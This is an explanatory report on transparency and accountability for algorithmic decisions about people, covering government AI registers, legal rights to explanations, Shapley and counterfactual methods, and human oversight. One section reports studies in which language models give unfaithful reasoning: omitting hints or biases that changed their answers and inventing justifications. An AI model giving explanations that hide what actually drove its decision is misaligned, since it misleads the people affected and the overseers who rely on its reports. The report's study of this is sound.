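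Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, to see whether they list the same systems. They matched 48 of the collection's 65 Norwegian entries to Norway's register, but only 9 of 168 Dutch entries and 6 of 135 British ones to those countries' registers. An unmatched system may still be in the national register, since names and definitions vary, but a register can't be assumed to be a complete count.

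The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. It has been mandatory for central government departments since February 2024. According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool they had identified by that March. The target did not cover the departments' associated public bodies or tools that nobody had identified. Some records have little to do with decisions about people. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) includes a weather-forecasting supercomputer among its examples.

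The Netherlands launched its register in December 2022, after a scandal over childcare benefits. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud and demanded repayment, often of tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a model to choose applications for checks, and one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who checked the flagged applications could not see why the model had flagged them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

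A register entry that listed citizenship as a risk factor could have alerted lawyers and journalists years earlier. It would not have revealed the other main cause of the harm, a policy under which parents could lose their entire benefit over a small error. The scandal came to light because parents' lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept demanding documents.

Canada's federal register opened in November 2025 with systems from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and that 24% of entries did not specify their data. Some entries described their source only as "data from SharePoint". The entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise errors. Das and colleagues warn that such a register offers "visibility without contestability", because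 readers can find a system but not a way to challenge it.

New York City's Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use for decisions that materially affect the public. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported tools. The increase may reflect better reporting, greater use, or both.

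One entry describes a tool that ranks child protection investigations so that staff can give an extra quality check to about 3,000 of the 50,000 each year. The agency discloses the amount of training data and says that investigators do not see the scores, but gives no error rates. Agencies also don't have to disclose what they paid, as a city official confirmed in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024).

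New York City relies on agencies to report their own tools and cannot independently verify every submission. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Comptroller found the city still had no complete inventory and no formal process for public concerns about AI. A new city office to assess the tools and handle complaints was due by June 2026, but the city had announced little about its work beyond a budget for six posts. The problem extends to New York State, where only 13 of about 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public, according to Zou (2026) in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*.

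**The European Union.** The AI Act provides for a mostly public EU database of high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, so the database will list little before then. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* explains that developers will also have to register, in less detail, systems that have a use listed as high-risk but that they have judged not to be high-risk. The European Commission had proposed dropping this requirement. Keeping it was sensible because it makes claimed exemptions visible, which New York City's hiring law does not. But private deployers do not have to register, so a job applicant could find a hiring tool in the database without learning which employers use it.

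### Who acts on the information

Few people affected by a system will look it up in a register. In UK research described in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, members of the public said they might not look for the records themselves but wanted specialists to scrutinise them on their behalf.

Specialists have used information about systems to force changes. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their test of face classifiers, the companies they named released more accurate versions. In 2020, the UK Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after campaigners challenged the tool in court. The Dutch system SyRI combined government records to flag people for fraud investigations. A Dutch court struck down its legal basis the same year, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked.

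The decisive information in each of these cases came from an independent test or a lawsuit, not from a routine register entry. In the SyRI case, the court acted because information was missing. Registers can still help journalists and lawyers learn that a system exists, which they need to know before they can request documents or find people it has affected. Entries would be more useful if they included test results and a contact who was required to reply.

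The UK has evaluated whether its records increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Trust is a poor measure of success, because an accurate record of a bad system should reduce trust. A better measure would be how often a record led someone to find and correct a fault.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Developers often refuse to disclose how a system works because competitors could copy it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence although the defendant could not examine how COMPAS had weighed the factors in his risk score, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The court required only that judges receive written warnings about the tool's limits. But in 2017, a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a case against their school district, which used scores from secret software when deciding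 whom to dismiss. The teachers had no way to check whether their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle when information can be disclosed to a limited audience. Canada's directive reserves the government's right to inspect and test proprietary software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts do so, with protection against leaks. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that a company citing trade secrecy against a person's request for information must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Colorado's draft rules let a developer withhold trade secrets from deployers, but the developer must cite its legal authority and still provide the required information in a form that does not reveal the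 secrets.

Outsiders can also learn a great deal about a system without seeing its formula. ProPublica, for example, measured COMPAS's error rates from public records. Trade secrecy is therefore a reasonable ground for keeping source code out of a public register, but a poor one for hiding a system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses or its results for each group.

Officials also worry that people will game published rules. The UK allows departments to withhold details for this reason, and the Dutch government used the same argument to keep SyRI's risk indicators secret. The risk depends on how easily someone can change an indicator without changing what it is meant to measure. If a fraud model flags claims for round sums, dishonest claimants who learn this will avoid round sums. But applicants cannot easily change their age or nationality, and a borrower who pays bills on time to improve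 a credit score has become a better risk. An agency can usually publish the kinds of data it uses and disclose exact thresholds only to inspectors. This would have revealed the Dutch tax authority's use of citizenship without helping fraudsters.

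## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A register or public notice describes a system in general, but a person who has been refused a loan or lost a job needs to know what happened in their own case. An explanation can help that person correct an error, contest the decision, or get a different result next time, and each of these aims requires different information. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed similar aims in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017).

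To correct an error, a person has to see the data used in the decision and know how much each item affected it. In 2016, New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS rated him high risk. He discovered that staff had answered one of the questions about him wrongly, but he couldn't show how much that answer had raised his score because the weights were a trade secret.

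To contest a decision, a person also needs to know the criterion behind it. An applicant may agree that her records show a two-year career gap and still argue that the gap is irrelevant to her ability. To get a different result next time, she needs to know which changes would be enough and whether she can make them. Learning that older applicants score higher would not help her, because she cannot change her age.

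### Credit notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender must generally notify applicants of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them within 60 days. It can't simply write that an applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. These rules apply even to lenders that don't understand their own models. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually used, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

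The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps people find errors in reports about them. A lender that refuses an application because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. Employers that reject someone because of a background report must also identify its source, but the Act doesn't require them to explain why the report counted against the applicant.

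### The EU right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer as not creditworthy.

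The Court ruled that the customer had a right to know the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company might meet this standard by telling the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

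The right applies only to decisions made without real human involvement, but the Court has interpreted this condition broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives the score relies heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid the duty by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

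Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also applies when a person makes the final decision. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision". The right covers almost all the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The rules for high-risk systems apply to stand-alone systems only from December 2027, so people probably can't rely on this right before then.

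### Colorado's rules on reasons, inferences and scores

Colorado's 2026 act requires explanations for many more decisions than US credit law does, including those about jobs, housing and insurance. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026, but that they were not yet final in early December. A deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision and answer requests for more information within 15 days. If a recruiter saw an applicant's score before deciding, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision, so an employer can't avoid explaining a decision just by saying that a human made it.

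Colorado's adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A bank may therefore have to explain why its software sent an existing customer's debt to a collection agency.

The August draft by the Colorado Department of Law describes in detail what an explanation should contain, though the department revised the draft before adopting it. The deployer would have to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason was an inference, the deployer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it, such as an employer's guess about an applicant's socioeconomic status based on their location and past jobs. If the reason was a score, the deployer would have to tell the person the score. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord asks for a larger deposit because software scored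 a tenant's risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, based on the tenant's rental history and credit score.

The draft also required deployers to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580, and any missing information that prevented a decision in the person's favour. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law, so it would be risky to use a model that nobody at the company can explain.

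Some of the draft's sample explanations are much more useful than others. One tells a home buyer that their income is above a grant programme's limit of $75,000, which the buyer can check against a payslip. But the draft also accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason, and a patient could do little with that. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on a later draft, makes the same criticism in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If the employer says it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

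The draft also left a gap for employers that use background reports. In one example, an employer's software uses such a report to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If the employer sends the other 77 the notice required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it only has to add details about the software, its data and the applicants' rights. It would not have to give the principal reasons for its decision, and the federal notice doesn't have to include them either.

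Once people have an explanation, they can ask the deployer to correct false facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. The tenant in the example could correct a false record of unpaid rent but could not demand a lower risk score on other grounds. California's rules, which apply to fewer systems, let people request the output and information about how the system used their data to produce it.

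Without seeing their score, a person may not be able to tell whether they narrowly missed the cut-off or were far below it. Businesses object to disclosing scores. Crenshaw argued that people could use them to work out how a model operates, and that companies should only have to disclose the kinds of data behind a score. But one person's score would reveal little about a model with dozens of inputs.

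### One loan, two correct explanations

Suppose a lender calculates a score from an applicant's income, in units of €10,000, and the number of missed payments:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

The lender approves applicants who score at least 6. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed one payment scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5, so the lender refuses the loan.

This model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The applicant can check the data, repeat the arithmetic and object to the weights. But someone who knows the entire formula still has to choose which fact to call the reason for the refusal.

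One method, feature attribution, divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the features. Suppose the average applicant earns €50,000 and has missed one payment, which gives a score of 7. The refused applicant scores 5. Income accounts for all of the 2-point difference, and the missed payment accounts for none of it because both applicants have one.

A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change that would have led to a different decision.

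| | Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | €40,000 | 1 | 5 | Refused |
| Higher income | €45,000 | 1 | 6 | Approved |
| No missed payment | €40,000 | 0 | 8 | Approved |

Both explanations are correct, but they lead to different advice. An applicant who sees only the attribution would look for a better-paid job and ignore the missed payment. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, correcting the record would be enough to get the loan immediately.

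### How Shapley values work

The most widely used attribution method comes from a 1953 paper by the economist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The method replaces the reference applicant's features with the real applicant's, one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

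For a feature i in a set F of n features, the Shapley value is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

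Two features can be changed in only two orders, each with a weight of ½. In the loan example, changing income from €50,000 to €40,000 lowers the score from 7 to 5 in either order, so the Shapley value for income is ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2) = −2. The value for missed payments is 0.

The order matters when features interact. Suppose the lender deducts another 2 points from anyone who earns less than €45,000 and has missed more than one payment. An applicant with €40,000 and two missed payments then scores 8 − 6 − 2 = 0, which is 7 points below average. If income changes first, it lowers the score by 2, from 7 to 5. If it changes second, it lowers the score by 4, from 4 to 0. The Shapley value for income is the average of these two changes, −3. The value for missed payments is −4, so each feature accounts for half of the extra deduction.

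Shapley values always add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference score, and a feature that never changes the score gets a value of zero. The main argument for the method is that only one formula has these properties and also meets two other conditions, on equal treatment of features and on adding models together. But with 20 features there are more than a million possible sets of features, so software usually has to estimate the values or use shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

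### Choosing the comparison

The choice of reference applicant can change the principal reason given for a credit decision, and the mathematics does not determine which applicant to use. The official commentary on US credit notices allows several methods, including comparing the person with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the minimum for approval.

In the loan example, comparing the refused applicant with all applicants makes income the main reason. Suppose that half of those who barely qualified earned €30,000 and had missed no payments, while the other half earned €45,000 and had missed one. On average, they earned €37,500 and had missed half a payment. Compared with them, the refused applicant gains 0.5 points for income and loses 1.5 points for the missed payment. The lender could therefore name either factor as the main reason and still follow the commentary.

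Software must also fill in values for the features it has not yet changed. If it takes these values from other applicants at random, it can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. If it takes them only from similar applicants, it can attribute influence to a feature that the model does not use. For example, it may attribute part of income's effect to postcode because the two are correlated. An applicant would then spend time disputing a factor that played no part in the decision.

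### How counterfactual explanations work

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If x is the applicant's data, x′ is the changed data, and f is the model, the search is:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 6

Here d measures the size of the change, and 6 is the cut-off in the loan example. The method produces advice in ordinary language and can do so without revealing the model's formula. It also fits the Court of Justice's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that companies explain how different data would have changed the result.

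Defining a small change is difficult. Nothing in the model determines whether €5,000 more income is a larger change than one fewer missed payment, so the developer has to decide. The developer can exclude features that people cannot change, such as age, but this might hide that age was decisive. It therefore makes sense to give several counterfactuals and to disclose important fixed features separately.

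An applicant can also follow the advice and still be refused. If they change jobs to earn €45,000, they may lose points for years with the same employer, or the lender might retrain the model before they reapply. A lender that names an income target could reasonably promise to honour it for a few months, as long as nothing else in the application gets worse.

### Evidence that explanations disagree

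*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most, and sometimes about whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper had encountered such disagreements at work and typically chose between methods by habit or intuition.

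Counterfactual methods also disagree. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) generated more than 192,000 explanations with 12 methods on 40 datasets and found high levels of disagreement. A company that wants to conceal an embarrassing factor can therefore choose an explanation that leaves it out.

Some disagreement between explanations is harmless, since the two explanations of the loan decision are both true. But people may use an attribution to predict what would happen if they changed something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently complex models, Shapley values and similar methods can be no better at this than random guessing. To help someone get a different result, the developer should test actual changes to the application.

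### Reasons given by language models

A language model can explain its own decision fluently, but the explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not describe what produced the answer. Early evidence came from Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

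Later models that write out long reasoning before answering have the same problem. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Training Claude to answer more questions correctly made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

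Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though less often in better models. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether place A is further south than place B, and then whether B is further south than A. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, and invented a justification each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

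The most relevant evidence comes from decisions about people. In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, the models' reasoning did not reveal their bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for hidden biases in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The search found that some models' decisions depended on factors their explanations did not mention, such as an applicant's fluency in Spanish or the formality of their writing.

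The models in the 2025 tests are now old. Stated reasoning can also be more informative when a task is too hard to complete without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks. But a model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to favour one name over another, so explanations of hiring decisions are particularly likely to omit this kind of influence.

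A lender or employer that copies a language model's reasons into a rejection letter may give false reasons without knowing it. It can test a reason by running the application many times with and without the relevant fact. If the model rejects a loan application in 90% of runs whether or not a missed payment is included, the missed payment was probably not decisive. The lender or employer should also vary facts missing from the explanation, because an accurate explanation can still leave out the most important factor.

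### The case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use simple models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, the organisation could use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that matches 90% of decisions is wrong about the other 10%, and the people affected can't tell which group they are in.

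Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models are less accurate. One of her example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. Anyone can see that the first rule treats young men and young women differently and can object to it, although that doesn't make the predictions fair.

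When many models are about equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple. In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO held a competition to build opaque models that predict loan repayment and explain them. Rudin's team submitted a model that people could understand directly, and it was about as accurate as the best opaque models the team had tried.

Simple models work best on tables of meaningful facts, such as income and payment history. They are much less successful with photographs, speech and free text, so Rudin's argument applies more easily to a credit score than to a system that reads cover letters. A simple type of model can also be hard to understand if it is large. Few applicants could make sense of a sum with 500 terms, even though each term is easy to calculate.

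If a simple model is right one percentage point less often than a complex one, it makes 10,000 more wrong decisions per million applications. Simplicity can also harm disadvantaged groups. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) showed mathematically that a rule using only a few features treats different people alike. They also showed that, under their assumptions, a more complex rule could be both more accurate and fairer. For example, a lender that looks only at income will overlook a poor applicant who has always paid rent on time.

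These replies justify comparing models, but not assuming that the opaque one is better. A lender can train both kinds on the same records and compare their accuracy and their results for each group. If the differences are negligible, the simple model is preferable because its explanations are exact. If the opaque model is clearly better, the lender has to weigh that benefit against explanations that may mislead some of the people it refuses.

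When applications contain free text, an employer can combine the two approaches by using a language model to extract facts, such as the length of relevant experience, and a short published formula to turn them into a score. If the model recorded four months instead of fourteen, the applicant could see the mistake and calculate how correcting it would change the score. The extraction step would remain opaque, and the employer would still have to test whether it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

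## How human oversight of a decision is meant to work

Human oversight is meant to catch a mistake before the decision takes effect, whereas an explanation reaches people after a decision has gone against them. The phrase "human in the loop" covers several different jobs, and what the overseer needs depends on the job.

### Advising, approving and monitoring

A person can make a decision with a computer's advice, as a judge does when reading a risk score before setting bail. A person can also approve a system's outputs, as a benefits officer does when confirming or rejecting each refusal that software proposes. Or a person can monitor the system, as a manager does when watching thousands of automatic loan decisions with the power to switch off the model.

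| | Deciding with advice | Approving each output | Monitoring many decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The full case, and what the score leaves out | The full case, and the reasons for the output | Error rates, complaints and results by group |
| Competence | Ability to decide the case without the score | Ability to recognise a wrong output | Knowledge of statistics and of how the system fails |
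| Time | Enough to decide the case | Enough to read each file | Regular checks and samples |
| Authority | To depart from the score | To reject an output without asking permission | To stop the system and reopen past decisions |
| Motive | No penalty for disagreeing | No reward for speed alone | No stake in keeping the system running |

A judge who is given a score would have to study the case even without it. A benefits officer who is asked to approve an automated decision can do so without studying the case, so approval is much easier to do badly.

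People often don't have time to review each decision carefully before approving it. The employers that used pymetrics received an average of 2,404 applications per position, and reading them at three minutes each would take 120 hours. A person monitoring the decisions could read a random sample of 200 applications in ten hours. This would probably reveal a fault that affected many applicants, but it would miss most individual mistakes.

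*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar list by Sterz and colleagues. On their view, overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, are in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job well. Even a well-trained officer cannot correct a wrong output if they are not allowed to reject it.

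### When a decision counts as automated under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a social benefit or an online loan application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: a company may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

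The rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding any human step might take a decision outside it. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, which say that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice made it even harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023, which treats a credit score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

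The Court rejected this argument because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court added that accepting the argument would leave a gap in the law, because the lender would have to explain a decision without knowing how the agency had calculated the score, while the agency would know but have no duty to explain. The Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score, so a bank that approves a fair number of applicants with low scores may still fall outside the ruling.

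In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority enforced Article 22 against Uber with a fine of €824,990,000, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software with no human involvement to suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and to permanently remove those whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

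### The AI Act, California and Colorado

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to every high-risk system, including those that only advise a person. The developer must build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet, and neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

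California's rules do not apply to a decision if a human reviewer understands the system's output, analyses it properly and can change the decision. Colorado's 2026 act covers any output that "materially influences" an important decision, however carefully a person reviews it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado also covers some decisions about pay and prices, whereas California's rules cover only decisions to provide or deny something, such as a job or a loan.

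| Rule | What it covers | Does proper human involvement take the decision outside the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions made solely by automated means | Yes, unless an earlier score largely determines the result |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, whoever makes the final decision | No |
| California | Decisions made without human involvement | Yes |
| Colorado | Decisions that an output materially influences | No |

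### The incentive for a nominal sign-off

When a rule covers only fully automated decisions, a company can save money by adding a person who does very little. Suppose an employer pays someone to click "confirm" on 2,404 rejections. At five seconds each, the job takes a little over three hours, compared with about 120 hours at three minutes each. Every applicant gets the same result as before, but the employer can say that a human decided and that it owes applicants no special notice or way to opt out.

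A nominal sign-off would fail California's test and the European guidelines, but someone has to prove that it was nominal. In an earlier case against Uber, a Dutch court accepted the company's claim that employees had reviewed its decisions to remove drivers for suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that judgment in 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the court concluded their involvement was little more than symbolic.

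Derek Mobley's rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody read his application. Most rejected applicants have no such evidence, and a rejection sent during office hours does not provide it.

Colorado's approach removes this incentive, because a sign-off makes no difference if the output still influenced the decision. But a recruiter who studies every application carefully has the same duties as one who clicks "confirm", so the act doesn't reward employers for careful review. The approach is still better for duties to inform people, which add little burden when the review is real. A rule that bans or restricts automation needs some test of human involvement, and how well that test works depends on the records a regulator can demand.

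### Whether the EU has amended Article 22

Article 22 has not changed, although the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them, and to widen the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract. Currently, a lender whose staff could assess loans by hand may struggle to show that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, a human's ability to make the decision would not rule out the exception.

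The first draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped this change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that. By May, the idea had returned. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) kept the wording of a right, but its preamble said that a company could automate a decision that a human could also make.

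EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as plans.

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU rule. Rijo reports that since 5 February 2026 it has generally allowed significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

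### When overriding a system improves its decisions

Even a conscientious overseer can make decisions worse. For a yes-or-no decision, overturning a wrong output corrects it, and overturning a right output creates an error. Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overturns, and f the share of right outputs that the overseer overturns. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − h) + f(1 − e)

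This is lower than e only if:

**h × e > f × (1 − e)**

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong. An overseer who overturns 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones fixes 40 errors and introduces 90 new ones, so errors rise from 100 to 150. This happens even though the overseer is four times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, because there are nine times as many right outputs.

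The table shows the same overseer working with better and worse systems.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 120 | 70 | 250 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 99 | 105 |

How often an overseer disagrees with the system reveals little about the quality of the oversight. If a system makes 1,000 decisions with a 10% error rate, an overseer who overturns 130 of them could fix all 100 errors and spoil only 30 correct decisions. Another could overturn the same number but fix fewer errors and spoil more correct decisions. A company that cites its override rate as proof of meaningful review has shown that its staff can overrule the system, but not that they do so in the right cases.

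The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are refusals of benefits. At a 10% error rate, the overseer in the table grants benefits to 40 people who qualify and 90 who do not. The review is still worthwhile if leaving an eligible person without support is more than 2.25 times as bad as paying an ineligible one. An agency should make that value judgement before deciding how willing its overseers should be to intervene.

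### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. An officer might refuse a valid claim because the software recommended refusal, or overlook an obvious fraud because no warning appeared. In the formula, automation bias lowers h.

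The opposite tendency is unwarranted distrust, where a person rejects good recommendations because they come from a computer or because the person remembers one bad mistake. Researchers often call this algorithm aversion. It raises f.

Correcting one of these tendencies can worsen the other. Suppose officers review 1,000 decisions by a system with a 10% error rate, and overturn 40% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones. This reduces the errors from 100 to 78. After their manager warns them not to trust the software, they overturn 60% of wrong outputs and 8% of right ones. They now fix 60 errors but spoil 72 correct decisions, which leaves 112 errors. Overseers need to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and a general warning does not teach them how.

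### Why better systems are harder to oversee

As a system improves, the overseer has fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. An overseer who catches 40% of errors will add more errors than they remove if they overturn more than 4.4% of correct outputs when the system's error rate is 10%, or more than 0.4% when it is 1%.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. Someone who reviews 50 cases a day will encounter about five errors a day at a 10% error rate and one every two days at 1%. At 1%, a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time, so reviewers learn from experience that checking is a waste of effort. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise if the improved system has stopped making the obvious ones.

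Overseers can also lose the skills they need. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators to take over when something unusual happens, but without the routine work, operators get too little practice to do this. A loan officer who has approved a model's outputs for five years may no longer be able to assess a difficult application alone.

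Sending only doubtful cases to a person can help. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and can flag its 100 lowest-confidence outputs, 40 of which are wrong. An overseer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 10% of correct decisions would fix 16 of the flagged outputs and spoil six, reducing total errors from 100 to 90. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs would have raised the total to 150. However, nobody would check the 60 errors that were not flagged, so a monitor should also examine a random sample of the remaining outputs.

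### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world and argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, others stress that officials can override the system, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that they all depend on oversight that people mostly cannot provide, a claim that rests largely on experiments on how people use algorithmic advice.

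If Green is right about that, oversight rules do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency that could not otherwise justify using an unreliable risk score can adopt it by promising that an official will make the final decision. The Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, which relied on warnings to judges, shows how this can happen.

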